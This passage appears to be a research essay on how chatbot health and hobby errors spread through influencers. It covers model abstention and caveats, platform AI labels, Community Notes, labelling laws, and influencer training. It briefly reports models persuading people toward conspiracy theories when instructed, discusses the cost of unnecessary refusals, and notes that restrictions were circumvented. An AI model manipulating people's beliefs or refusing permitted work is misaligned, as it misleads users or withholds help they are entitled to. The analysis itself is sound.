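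A lack of caution may be easier to fix than missing knowledge. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told models to argue for conspiracy theories, and people who talked with the models came to believe the theories more. Adding an instruction to provide only accurate information greatly reduced the effect. However, many conspiracy theories are well-known falsehoods. An instruction to be accurate can't give a model information it lacks, such as the dose of an obscure extract.

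Developers also need to test whether the scripts that models draft for influencers repeat false claims. *MedRedFlag* (2026) tests whether models notice false assumptions in real patients' questions, and gives credit whenever the response directly addresses the assumption. That suits a patient who reads the whole response. For an influencer's script, the same scoring would give full credit to a note above the draft addressing the false claim, even if the draft repeated it.

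A model can also "correct" a premise that is true. An experienced shrimp keeper may know something that has never appeared in a book, and a model that replaces it with a popular myth makes her post worse. Explaining the disagreement and asking for her source is safer than changing the claim without telling her.

### When the user is an influencer

A caveat can help the influencer's followers only if she keeps it when she edits the answer. She can delete a warning at the end without changing the rest, and a link doesn't appear in a spoken video unless she adds it. If the model abstains or corrects a false premise, the answer itself changes, and she has to find the wrong dose elsewhere or put it back in order to post it.

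A model that corrects a wrong dose in fewer than a third of scripts can help followers more than one that adds a warning to every script. Suppose 100 influencers ask for scripts that contain the wrong dose. One model writes them all as requested and adds a warning to each. Fifteen influencers keep the warning, which matches the share of posts about medical tests that mentioned harms in the University of Sydney's report. Another model adds no warnings but corrects the dose in 30 scripts, and five influencers change it back. The first model leads to 15 posts with the wrong dose and a warning, and the second leads to 25 posts with the right dose.

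This reasoning rests on an invented example. None of these experiments tested whether a caveat or correction in a chat makes it into an influencer's post. The closest evidence comes from Costello and colleagues, who asked participants to write mock social media posts after discussing a conspiracy theory with a model. Chats that argued against the theory made the posts much more accurate, while chats that argued for it had little effect on them. This suggests that a correction can carry over into what people publish, and that people may hesitate to post a claim they have only just come to believe. But these participants were unsure about the theory and had nothing to sell, and a wrong dose is less embarrassing to share than a conspiracy theory.

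Warnings that an influencer can delete can still help, because she reads them even if her followers don't. An honest influencer who sees "this dose is for the dried herb" will probably fix the script. Where the model puts the qualification may also matter. If it writes "in a few small trials" into the first spoken line, the influencer has to rewrite the sentence to remove it, which takes more effort than deleting a paragraph at the end.

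When a model abstains, it leaves a gap in the script that the influencer may fill from memory or from a seller's website. Premise correction avoids this problem by giving her something to use instead.

### The costs of caution

Every unnecessary refusal deprives someone of a useful answer. With the 80% minimum in the aquarium example, the chatbot avoids 18 errors but withholds 12 right answers, some of which might have saved a tank. The loss is probably greatest in niche communities, where models' confidence is lowest and there may be nobody else to ask.

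Users who are refused an answer can also ask another chatbot. If the people behind all 30 refused questions switch to one that is equally knowledgeable but never abstains, the 18 errors come back. If a third of them switch, about six come back. An influencer with a video to finish that evening may be more likely to switch than someone who is just curious.

Switching to a less cautious chatbot can be easy for users because chatbots differ so much. Flathers and colleagues found that 21 of their 41 models gave a not-a-doctor disclaimer in fewer than 2% of answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus gave one in 91%. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* reports that one chatbot refused to recommend remedies much more often than others did, and that researchers could often get around the restrictions. If only one company makes its model more cautious, the benefit may be smaller than tests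 of that model suggest.

A developer could reserve the strictest rules for requests for text that someone plans to publish, but a model often can't identify those requests. An influencer may ask for a script, or for "a short, friendly explanation" that she then reads out on camera. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 requests for short health texts are for publication, and a detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It will flag 40 requests correctly and 95 wrongly, so about 70% of its flags will be wrong.

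The harm to the 95 people wrongly flagged depends on how the model responds. Refusing their requests would deny them an answer for no good reason, while checking the facts more carefully before writing would only delay it by a few seconds. Correcting false premises doesn't require a detector, because a private user also benefits from being given the right dose.

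## Platform labels, correction notes and limits on sharing

After the nutrition influencer has posted the wrong dose, the platform can add a provenance label so that viewers know AI played a part, or a correction note explaining that 1,500 milligrams is the dose for the dried herb. It can also make the video harder to share or show it to fewer people.

Unlike a provenance label, a correction note can help a follower decide how many herbal capsules to take, but someone who knows the right dose has to write the note. A platform can add a label without knowing anything about herbs, so labels are much easier to apply to millions of posts.

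### How platforms find AI content

The simplest way to label AI-generated posts is to ask the people uploading them. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August and September 2026 and found that all four let creators label their own posts. All except X require labels on some realistic content. Self-labelling depends on honesty, and the operator of an AI-generated doctor has good reason not to disclose it. Labels may also reduce engagement for honest creators, as they did in research cited in the audit.

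Platforms can also read a file's metadata, where many AI tools record how they made the file, often in a standard format called C2PA. Screenshots don't keep this record, and platforms often remove it. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own test posts, most of the original signals were gone.

A watermark is part of the picture or sound itself. Some watermarks are visible logos, which people can crop out or overlook. Others, such as Google's SynthID, are patterns that only software can detect. In the audit, the signals that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools look for mostly survived uploading. But a platform has to check for each company's watermark, and some AI tools don't add a hidden one.

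The fourth method is software that looks for traces of AI in the content. YouTube introduced such a system in May 2026. Because it makes mistakes, creators can usually remove the labels it adds, according to YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content*. This protects people whose real footage is wrongly labeled, but it also lets dishonest creators remove correct labels.

To see how well these methods work together, Rijsbosch and colleagues used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. They uploaded the files without disclosing that they were AI-generated and checked for labels 24 hours later.

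| Platform | Files uploaded | Files labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 17 | 14 (82%) |
| TikTok | 17 | 10 (59%) |
| X | 17 | 7 (41%) |
| YouTube | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| All four | 59 | 36 (61%) |

In 18 of the 23 misses, free tools could read a signal in the file, so better checking would have caught most of them. TikTok, for example, missed both files from OpenAI's tools, while Instagram and X labelled them.

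Platforms did worse on real posts. The researchers examined 500 of 10,722 collected posts by hand. Among those found through searches for words such as "war" and "flood", 43 were deepfakes, and only 14 of these (33%) had a label. With so few deepfakes, the true labeling rate could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to almost half. The searches didn't target health or hobbies, where the rate may be different.

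Viewers can miss the labels that platforms add. About 40% of Instagram's labels and 18% of YouTube's appeared only in the post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open.

### Scripts that a person reads aloud

The nutrition influencer's video is real footage of her in her own kitchen, and only the words came from AI. YouTube says creators don't have to disclose using AI "to create or improve a video outline, script, thumbnail, title or infographic", to generate ideas, or to clone their own voice for a voiceover.

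The other platforms' rules don't cover her either. Meta may require a label on realistic video or audio that was digitally created or altered, but its rule doesn't mention scripts. TikTok (2024) required labels for realistic scenes or people, and its rule still focused on these when Rijsbosch and colleagues checked it in August 2026. X doesn't require creators to label anything.

Meta's rules can require a label on accurate advice while leaving AI-generated errors unlabeled. They call for a label when a dietitian uses an AI voice to read out advice she wrote and checked herself, but not when the influencer reads out a chatbot's wrong dose in her own voice. The shrimp moderator's written post doesn't need a label either.

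TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* (2026) reports that Instagram tightened its rules in September 2026 and will stop recommending profiles that feature an AI-generated person without disclosing it. Their operators can regain recommendations by adding a disclosure label. The change should make it harder for these profiles to find new followers, though existing followers can still see their posts. Creators who merely use AI in their work don't need the profile label.

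A stricter disclosure rule would be hard to enforce. Once someone reads an AI-written script aloud, it has no metadata or hidden watermark, and software examining the video would correctly conclude that the person is real. The platform would have to rely on the influencer's word. Provenance labels therefore miss the main way a trusted person passes a model's error on to followers, and they are more useful against synthetic personas.

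### How provenance labels affect belief

Most experiments on provenance labels measure how followers judge a single post, usually from a stranger. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed 16 news headlines to nearly 2,000 Americans. Half the headlines were true and half were false, and ChatGPT had written half of each. Some participants saw AI labels, some saw false headlines labeled as false, and some saw no labels. Participants rated either how accurate each headline was or how likely they were to share it.

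On a six-point scale, the AI label lowered ratings by 0.17 points and the "false" label by 0.56. The AI label had a similar effect on true and false headlines, so it made people slightly more doubtful without helping them tell the two apart. It also lowered ratings when the researchers put it on human-written headlines. The label's effect on willingness to share was too small to distinguish from chance.

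A second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, tested what participants thought "AI-generated" meant. The label lowered ratings when it came without an explanation or when participants learned that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. It had no significant effect when they learned that AI had only polished the text or written a first draft.

If platforms extended labels to scripts, an accurate label on the influencer's video would explain that AI drafted the script and she edited it, which is the kind of explanation that removed the effect. A vaguer label might make followers more cautious, but partly by leading them to overestimate what the AI did.

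In most other experiments, labels also reduced belief. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, tested labels on misleading AI images with 7,579 participants. Labels describing how the image was made and labels warning that it could mislead both reduced belief. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested a labelled article on a random sample of British adults, which represents the public better than the volunteers in most such studies. The label made the article seem less accurate but had few wider effects.

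A recurring problem is that labels also affect true posts. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 participants in which labels reduced both belief and sharing even when the claim was true. A real nurse who illustrates accurate advice with an AI image could therefore lose credibility along with the fake doctors.

In an experiment reported in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang asked 433 people in China to rate eight social media posts about food and disease, four of them false. A red notice saying that AI had generated the text made the true posts less credible and the false ones more credible. Lin and Zhang suggest that people may think of AI as objective but poor at explaining things, and that positive attitudes to AI in China may have contributed.

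Another possible explanation is that the notice simply made participants less sure of their own judgement. Lin and Zhang had picked false posts that people already rated low and true posts that people rated fairly high, so this doubt would move both sets of ratings towards the middle. The study needs to be repeated with false posts that people find convincing, because they would probably find a post giving the wrong dose of a herbal extract convincing.

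Labels may also change what people think of a message without changing how much it persuades them. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested messages about public policy on 1,601 Americans and found them about as persuasive with an AI label as without one. An earlier version of the paper (2025) lists the topics as geoengineering, drug imports, college athletes' pay and the liability of social media platforms. Few people have firm views on most of these, so they are a reasonable comparison for an unfamiliar supplement. But a follower who is told what dose to take has to trust the source, while a policy argument can be sound no matter who wrote it.

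### Trust in posts without a label

If people expect platforms to label AI content, they may take a missing label as a sign that a post is genuine. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested this with Instagram-style posts in Germany. Seeing some labelled images made people rate the unlabelled ones as slightly more authentic. This increase was about one-fifth as large as the drop for labelled images. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also reports that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Altay and Gilardi found no significant effect, perhaps because they used headlines instead of images.

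An effect one-fifth as large can still matter if most AI images have no label. Suppose a label lowers an image's perceived authenticity by 10 points and raises that of unlabelled images by 2. If platforms label 33% of deepfakes, as in the audit, the average change over all deepfakes is

0.33 × (−10) + 0.67 × 2 ≈ −2 points

Labelling a third of the deepfakes achieves only a fifth of what labelling all of them would. If platforms labelled fewer than one in six, deepfakes would on average seem more authentic than if there were no labels. Both figures are correct only if labels make unlabelled images seem more authentic by the same amount however many labels people see, which the experiment didn't test.

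The influencer's video would always be in the unlabelled group. Viewers would be right to think the footage is authentic, but some might also assume that she wrote the advice herself.

### Community Notes on X

Correction notes address the claim itself. The best-studied system is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write notes on misleading posts and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note publicly only if enough raters find it helpful, including raters who have tended to disagree with each other in the past.

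*Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites an experiment in which notes made people better at identifying misleading posts. Participants across the political spectrum also trusted notes more than flags that gave no explanation. In another experiment, notes worked better than links to news articles against rumours of good news, but worse against rumours of bad news. A claim that a herb balances blood sugar is good news, so a note may work better against it than a link.

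Evidence on sharing concerns a later step, when posts spread among followers. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) estimates how many more reposts each post would have received without its note.

| Type of post | Average change in reposts after a note |
|---|---|
| Right-leaning | −393 (−55%) |
| Left-leaning | −198 (−42%) |
| Single video | −312 |
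| Single image | −303 |
| Text only | −137 |

These effects are large, but they come from popular posts, and notes had larger effects on posts that had already spread widely. A reduction of 137 reposts is impossible for a hobby post that would get only 40 in total. Notes attached late had less effect and may have drawn attention to posts that people had stopped sharing.

Other estimates of the effect of notes conflict. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* describes one study in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 61% on average, and a later one by the same researchers that found no effect on engagement. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) cites a finding that posts with a "misleading" note got 37% fewer reposts than posts that raters judged not misleading. This is weak evidence that notes reduce sharing,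 because the two kinds of post may differ in other ways.

The same review reports that notes make authors more likely to delete their posts. An honest leader such as the shrimp moderator would probably delete the post at once. But some accounts gain likes and followers after receiving a note, and an influencer who sells the extract might welcome the attention.

Delay is a more basic problem. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 notes on health-related posts. The median time from a misleading post to its first note was 10.4 hours, and raters took another 7.2 hours to reach a verdict. Raters never reached a verdict on 87.9% of the notes, so the public never saw them.

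Suppose a false post would get 1,000 reposts, 700 of them before a note appears. A note that halves the remaining 300 prevents 150 reposts, or 15% of the total. If only 12% of proposed notes appear, notes reduce reposts by an average of about 1.8% across all the posts that someone tried to correct. The average could be higher if volunteers concentrate on the posts that spread furthest. In the shrimp example, a note that appears after 18 hours is too late for everyone who treated a tank on the first evening.

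### Finding enough qualified raters

Finding enough raters is hard even among all the users of X, and it would be harder in a hobby community. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 serious shrimp keepers volunteer to rate notes, and 60 of those volunteers watch the aquarium channel that recommended the copper medicine. If one in ten of those viewers rates a note on the video, the note gets six ratings. At the same rates, a forum with 500 members would have five volunteers, and most notes would get no ratings.

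Six raters might be enough if they knew about fish medicines. If five independent raters are each right 80% of the time, a majority of them will be right 94% of the time. But if most keepers believe a myth and each rater is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right 32% of the time, and adding more raters like them will lower that further. Community Notes instead requires agreement between people who usually disagree, but this doesn't solve the problem, because two keepers with opposite politics can easily share the same wrong belief about copper.

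AI could supply some of the missing labour. *Beyond the Crowd* proposes using language models to help write and evaluate notes more quickly. On X, users already publicly ask the chatbot Grok about posts. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites preliminary evidence that such replies can correct dangerous claims, but also other work in which language models made false claims look respectable. A fast note from a good model is probably better than none for common health myths, but in the case of the copper medicine, the model may make the same error as the moderator's chatbot. Its note could then support the moderator against the one member who had read the label.

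A specialist forum can manage without platform labels, correction notes or limits on sharing if one knowledgeable person replies early to misinformation and the moderators pin the reply to the top. This doesn't require a panel of raters.

### Accuracy prompts, reshare limits and ranking

Platforms can also slow the spread of a claim without judging whether it is true. One way is to show an accuracy prompt, which asks people to think about whether a post is accurate before they share it. In survey experiments, mostly with headlines about politics and COVID-19, these prompts have made people somewhat less willing to share false claims. They help people who would recognise an error if they paid attention, but a keeper who trusts the moderator will consider the advice about copper medicine, decide it is accurate and share it anyway.

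A reshare limit makes it slower or harder to pass on a post. WhatsApp, for example, restricts how many chats a user can forward a message to at once. The effect on total exposure depends on the resharing number, R. With a direct audience of 6,000, total exposure is 6,000 / (1 − R). The table shows how this total changes if a limit halves R.

| R before the limit | Exposures before | Exposures after | Reduction |
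|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7,500 | 6,667 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 12,000 | 8,000 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 30,000 | 10,000 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 60,000 | 10,909 | 82% |

Reshare limits work best on claims that pass through many people, such as a rumour forwarded from chat to chat. They do little when most people hear a claim directly from an influencer, which may be common in niche communities. An accuracy prompt that persuaded one in ten people not to share would have an even smaller effect. It would reduce an R of 0.5 to 0.45 and cut total exposures by 9%.

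Reduced ranking means showing a post to fewer people in feeds and recommendations. It can shrink the direct audience as well as R. If a platform halves the aquarium channel's direct audience, total exposures also halve, whatever R is. Reduced ranking could therefore curb a popular influencer's reach more than a reshare limit would, though it doesn't affect followers who go straight to her page.

The platform still needs a reason to reduce a post's ranking. A correction note would be a sensible one, but *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* reports that neither X nor Meta automatically reduced the reach of posts with notes. Ranking posts lower because they involve AI would penalise accurate posts and miss the influencer's script. Reducing the reach of all health posts from people without qualifications would also limit patients who share useful experience.

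These calculations show what a limit could achieve if it worked as intended. There is little evidence of how R changes when a platform restricts sharing in a small community, where people can also repeat a claim in their own words or post it on another site.

### Labelling laws in December 2026

The European Union's main rules are in Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output in a form that software can read. EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus* notes that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. Content published before August doesn't need a label.

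People and companies that use AI to make a deepfake must visibly disclose that they used AI. Under the European Commission's July 2026 guidelines, content is a deepfake if it realistically depicts someone who exists or could plausibly exist. An invented doctor in surgical scrubs qualifies even if he doesn't resemble any real doctor. Vitality Sphere's boxing broccoli probably doesn't, because nobody would think it was real.

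Article 50 also covers AI-generated text that someone publishes to inform people about matters of public interest. The publisher must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. A European business that published a chatbot's article unread, as Myers did in Idaho, could not rely on this exception. But an influencer who reads a chatbot's newsletter before sending it to her followers probably could, even if she misses the wrong dose, because the exception doesn't require the review to catch errors.

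Her video falls outside even that rule, because the footage is real and she speaks the text rather than publishing it. The shrimp moderator has another exemption. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't apply to individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, which could cover many social media users.

Platforms come under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, which requires those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to public health, elections and other public interests. The law lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure but doesn't require them.

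China's labelling rules, which took effect in September 2025, are broader in some respects and cover text as well as images, audio and video. Services that generate content must put hidden labels in the file's metadata and, in many situations, add visible ones. People who post AI content must declare it, and platforms must check for the hidden labels. But copying a script out of a chatbot does not copy the metadata, so the rule again depends on what the influencer chooses to declare. Lin and Zhang's experiment is a reason to test whether such labels make Chinese readers more or less cautious.

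A 2022 code of conduct in China also requires livestreamers who cover medicine, finance, law or education to hold a relevant professional qualification and register it with the platform. A similar rule elsewhere would affect many popular nutrition influencers, since most of those in Shine and Minehan's study had no verifiable nutrition qualifications.

A credential check would stop a fake doctor account whose operator can't produce a licence. It would do less to stop a real doctor who gives advice outside her field or repeats a chatbot's error within it. It could also silence experienced patients, and hobbies such as shrimp keeping have no licence to check.

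### Reporting harm and giving researchers access

DeVerna and colleagues argue that health authorities can't oversee AI advice because the harm it causes leaves no public record. They cite the bromide poisoning case that Illingworth's test was based on. The man's doctors learned only after days of treatment that he had consulted ChatGPT, and they never saw the conversation. When a drug harms a patient, by contrast, a doctor can file a report, and regulators can spot patterns across many reports.

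In May 2026 they proposed a similar system for AI. Users would have the right to retrieve their health conversations and show them to a doctor. AI companies would collect reports of harm and disclose which conversations their systems had flagged. Independent researchers would get ongoing access to AI systems and platform data, because a company that reports only on itself can decide what counts as harm.

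This would help most when the injured person used the chatbot. If a follower takes too much of the herbal extract, only the influencer can retrieve the conversation, and sending it in would mean admitting her mistake. A reporting form could still ask patients which video or account they had followed. If 30 people named different influencers who all gave the same wrong dose, investigators would have a good reason to ask the AI companies whether their models had been giving it too.

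Researchers' access to platform data depends partly on enforcing existing rules. The EU already requires the largest platforms to open data to researchers, but DeVerna and colleagues write that compliance has fallen well short. Rijsbosch and colleagues, for example, had to collect posts with their own software because the platforms' official research tools leave out AI labels.

DeVerna and colleagues also recommend that platforms label AI-generated health content and withhold it from wide distribution until experts have checked it and established where it came from. Withholding videos of synthetic doctors would be a far stronger measure than labeling them, because the check would happen before millions of people had watched. It would also take a lot of expert time. Many of the top health videos in Hallam's TikTok analysis showed signs of AI use, and experts would have to check all of them,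 including the accurate ones. A platform could reduce the work by reviewing only videos that were about to reach a large audience, and it could add popular health claims from human influencers to the same queue. An expert might then see the wrong dose even if nobody knew that a chatbot had supplied it.

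## Training influencers and relying on moderators

The main argument for working through opinion leaders is that one person who checks a claim protects everyone who would have heard it from them. If the nutrition influencer had compared the chatbot's dose with the label on her bottle, the platform would have had nothing to correct.

Suppose the aquarium channel is about to recommend the copper medicine, which would lead to 7,500 exposures. If the host has a 20% chance of catching the error first, the expected number of exposures is 6,000. Training that raised the chance to 50% would cut the expected number to 3,750 without having to teach thousands of viewers about copper. This works only if training changes what leaders do and their followers respond. Researchers have tested both steps, mostly in HIV prevention and medicine, but never with chatbot errors.

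### Popular men in gay bars

In the late 1980s, bartenders at gay clubs in a small American city named the customers who were most popular with other men. *HIV risk behavior reduction following intervention with key opinion leaders of population* (Kelly, St. Lawrence and colleagues, 1991) describes how the researchers trained these men to recommend safer sex to their friends. The training took four 90-minute sessions, and each man agreed to have at least 14 such conversations. The men wore badges with an unexplained logo so that people would ask about it.

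The share of men surveyed at the clubs who had had unprotected anal sex in the previous two months fell from 36.9% before the programme to 27.5% afterwards. It changed little or not at all in two similar cities without the programme. The result is encouraging, but only one city had trained leaders, so anything else that happened there at the time could have contributed. The men also reported their own behaviour, and some may have given the answer they thought their friends wanted.

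A much larger trial found no added benefit from trained leaders, as the NIMH Collaborative HIV/STD Prevention Trial Group reported in 2010 in *Results of the NIMH collaborative HIV/sexually transmitted disease prevention trial*. The researchers paired similar venues in China, India, Peru, Russia and Zimbabwe and randomly chose one of each pair to have trained leaders. According to aidsmap's *Popular opinion leaders add no benefit to intensive HIV prevention*, the venues included Russian trade school dormitories and Indian wine shops, and 18,147 people took part. Over two years, unprotected sex fell by about a third and new sexually transmitted infections fell by about a fifth, both in venues with trained leaders and in those without.

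Everyone in the trial had access to condoms, testing, treatment and counselling, and had three 45-minute interviews about their behaviour. The trial measured what the leaders added to all of this, so it doesn't show what they would achieve alone. It suggests that training leaders adds little where people already get good advice. For example, a shrimp forum might gain little from a trained moderator if every bottle of copper medicine had a large warning about shrimp on the front.

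These programmes also trained far more people than a handful of influencers. A core element of the method is training 15% of the target population, according to *Using opinion leaders to address intervention gaps in concussion prevention*. In a forum with 500 members, that would be 75 people. *Effects of Internet Popular Opinion Leaders (iPOL)* describes an online version for gay and bisexual men in Taiwan that trained 369 leaders over 12 weeks. With so many leaders, a man may hear the same advice from several friends, which matters if he wants confirmation before he changes a habit. Training one influencer to check her scripts is a different intervention, and the HIV trials provide only indirect evidence for it.

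### Respected doctors

Hospitals have used opinion leaders to persuade other doctors to follow medical guidelines. *Gathering opinion leader data for a tailored implementation intervention in secondary healthcare* cites one version of a review of these trials by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. Across the 18 studies in that version, leaders raised compliance with recommendations by a median of 12 percentage points, which would increase the number of doctors following a guideline from, for example, 50 in 100 to 62. But the results ranged from a 15-point fall to a 72-point rise.

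*Local opinion leaders* (Flodgren, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) updated the review without changing its conclusions. It remains uncertain whether patients benefited. *'It depends'*, an overview of 86 reviews, notes that the studies gave too little detail to show what makes a leader effective. A hospital that appoints a leader therefore can't be confident of getting the 12-point gain.

The medical trials are good evidence that opinion leaders can pass on a recommendation experts already agree on. But the nutrition influencer first has to notice that the chatbot's recommendation is wrong.

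### Harvard's experiment with TikTok creators

Motta, Liu and Yarnell (2024), in *Influencing the influencers*, tried to change what influencers post. They found 105 TikTok creators who regularly discussed mental health and had at least 10,000 followers on TikTok or Instagram. They randomly set aside 20 as controls and invited the other 85 to an online summit in spring 2023. They then randomly assigned 25 of the 42 who accepted to receive both the summit's sessions and a digital toolkit, and the other 17 to receive only the toolkit.

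The materials covered five themes, including the link between mental and physical health and the effects of discrimination. Research assistants looked for these themes in 3,465 videos from before and after the training, without knowing which group each creator was in. They dropped the fifth theme, climate change, because it rarely came up.

After the training, 26% of the videos by creators invited to the sessions used at least one theme, compared with 21% of the controls' videos. Both shares had fallen since before the training. The invited creators' share had fallen less, but the difference was well within what chance could produce (p = 0.62).

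The toolkit alone seemed to do better. The share of videos with a theme rose from 28% to 31% in that group and fell from just under a third to 21% among the controls. The estimated advantage over the controls was about 10 points and statistically significant, but most of it came from the controls' decline, and the toolkit group's 3-point rise could easily be chance. It is unclear why the controls used the themes less. There were only 20 controls, so a few busy creators who moved on to other subjects could have caused much of the decline.

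The controls also included people who would have turned down an invitation, whereas everyone in the trained groups had accepted one. Motta and colleagues acknowledge that such volunteers may be especially motivated, which could exaggerate the effect. The comparison between the two trained groups is fairer because the sessions were randomly assigned. There was no sign that adding the sessions to the toolkit helped. If the toolkit works, that is good news, because a PDF can be sent to thousands of influencers for little more than the cost of writing it.

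Trained creators' videos with the themes received 1.85 million views after the training, up from 1.04 million before. Motta and colleagues don't compare this rise with the controls' views, and one very popular video could account for much of it.

The results apply mainly to careful creators, because Motta and colleagues excluded anyone who had a harmful or misleading post among the posts they examined. A similar rule would have excluded most of the nutrition influencers in Shine and Minehan's study. Training those influencers could prevent the most errors, but they may be the least likely to accept an invitation.

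### What viewers learned

Two follow-up experiments looked at the audience. Harvard Chan School's *Training TikTok creators in mental health communication improves audiences’ mental health knowledge* reports a 4% increase in "knowledge construction", based on 188,169 comments on 1,882 videos by 49 creators.

In the appendix to *Training TikTok creators in mental health communication can benefit their audiences*, Liu, Motta and colleagues count a comment as basic knowledge construction if the viewer shares a personal experience, thought or example. The table shows the estimated share of such comments. Each trained group has its own comparison because the sessions began before the toolkit-only group received its materials.

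| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Toolkit only | 32.9% | 35.0% |
| Controls for the toolkit-only group | 31.6% | 29.6% |
| Sessions and toolkit | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| Controls for the sessions group | 32.8% | 29.3% |

The 4% difference combines a rise of about 2 points in the toolkit group with a fall of about 2 points among the controls. It measures how often people talked about themselves, which a false video can also prompt them to do. Comments that agreed, disagreed, asked questions or applied an idea elsewhere were better evidence that viewers had thought about the content, and these increased no more in the toolkit group than among the controls.

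The second experiment tested viewers' skills directly. In it, 1,000 Americans aged 14 to 22 each watched one of two videos by the lifestyle influencer Kenzie Brenna about supporting a friend in distress, one made before her training and the other after it. Glauser (2026) reports in *Influencing the Influencers* that 80% of those who saw the later video found it informative, compared with 60% for the earlier one. Viewers then tried to choose the best reply to a friend in each of six situations. Based on the published estimates, those aged 14 to 17 got about 2.0 right after the earlier video and 2.6 after the later one.

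In the earlier video, Brenna gave no advice and talked about how hard it was to support friends when she was exhausted herself. In the later one, she explained how to acknowledge a friend's feelings. The experiment therefore shows that young people can learn from an influencer's advice, but not that the training made her advice more accurate. Viewers learned from the later video even though they didn't rate it as significantly more trustworthy, and they might learn an incorrect dose just as readily.

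### What a trial of AI errors would measure

Harvard's materials included tips on evaluating research and spotting misleading images, but the researchers counted recommended themes rather than mistakes. A creator could raise her score by mentioning the link between mind and body, even if she repeated a chatbot's error in the same video.

A trial focused on AI could begin by giving each influencer 20 chatbot answers about her own subject, ten of them wrong, and asking which she would post. It would have to count both the wrong answers and the right answers she rejects. Suppose she rejects three wrong answers and one right answer before training, then six wrong and four right afterwards. She catches twice as many errors, but she still rejects only two more wrong answers than right ones, because she has become more suspicious of everything.

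Researchers would then need to track influencers' posts for several months. If participants agreed to share their chats with the model, reviewers could compare each of its answers with the finished post and see whether the influencer corrected an error, missed it or cut a warning. A survey of followers could measure what they believed and whether they acted on it. Such a study would trace information all the way from the model to the followers, which no existing trial does.

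Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose 20% of untrained influencers' posts contain a false claim and training reduces that to 15%. If posts were independent, researchers would need about 900 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But posts by the same influencer tend to be similar. With ten posts per influencer and a correlation of 0.3 between them, each group needs 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as many posts, or about 3,340 posts from 334 influencers. The two groups would therefore need 668 influencers in total, compared with the 42 who accepted Harvard's invitation.

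The trial should also count the people who refuse the training. If half of those invited accept and the training halves their errors, total errors fall by a quarter when both halves made equally many errors beforehand, but by only an eighth when those who refused made three-quarters of the errors.

### AI tools built on vetted evidence

An alternative to teaching influencers to check a general chatbot is to give them a more reliable one, as Murphy-Reuter and Burke-Garcia recommend in their commentary for the National Academy of Medicine. Their proposed tools would draw on a curated collection of peer-reviewed research, trace every claim to its source, and combine automated checks with review by independent experts. Creators would get real-time talking points in their own style and an alert when false information was spreading widely.

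Both work on such tools. Murphy-Reuter discloses that she receives no personal income from her nonprofit's model, VeriSciLM, but the conflict-of-interest statement doesn't mention Burke-Garcia's AI initiative. They cite the TikTok experiments to support the proposal, but those experiments used toolkits that experts had prepared and didn't test an AI tool.

A curated collection would keep out clinics' sales pages and old forum posts. It might not have prevented the wrong dose of the herbal extract, because the chatbot made that mistake despite linking to a review article. A second check could catch the mistake by comparing both the product and the dose with the source. Experts could catch it too, but they can't review every answer in real time, so they would probably have to concentrate on common questions. The shrimp moderator would gain less, since there may be no peer-reviewed research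 on her medicine.

A shared tool also changes how errors are distributed. Suppose 100 influencers each make a video about the extract. If they research it separately and each has a 5% chance of getting the dose wrong, about five videos will be wrong. If they all rely on a tool with a 1% chance of giving everyone the same wrong dose, there is a 99% chance that no video is wrong and a 1% chance that all 100 are. The average falls from five wrong videos to one, but when the tool is wrong, followers who look for a second opinion find the same mistake.

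If the tool's operator kept a record of who received the wrong dose, it could send all 100 influencers a correction on the same day. Someone would still have to discover the error first, and the influencers would have to pass the correction on to their followers.

### Rules about AI on Reddit

Moderators can act even when the person posting has had no training. Reddit is a good place to study them because each of its communities, called subreddits, writes its own rules. Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2024), in *AI Rules?*, collected these rules in July 2023 and again in November 2024. The share of subreddits with a rule about AI more than doubled between those dates, but only to 1.2%. Among the largest 1% of subreddits, it was 17%.

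One reason the figure is low is that most subreddits publish no rules at all. Of the 99,969 English-language subreddits that published rules, 4,251 (about 4%) had one about AI. These numbers are two years old and are probably higher now.

Rules about AI were more common in communities devoted to art or celebrities and less common in those that offer social support. They dealt with images more often than other kinds of AI content, and the most common concerns were quality and authenticity. This suits artists who don't want generated pictures among their drawings, but a group for people with an illness, where a chatbot's error could do more harm, may be less likely to have a rule than a sketching group.

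### How moderators spot AI text

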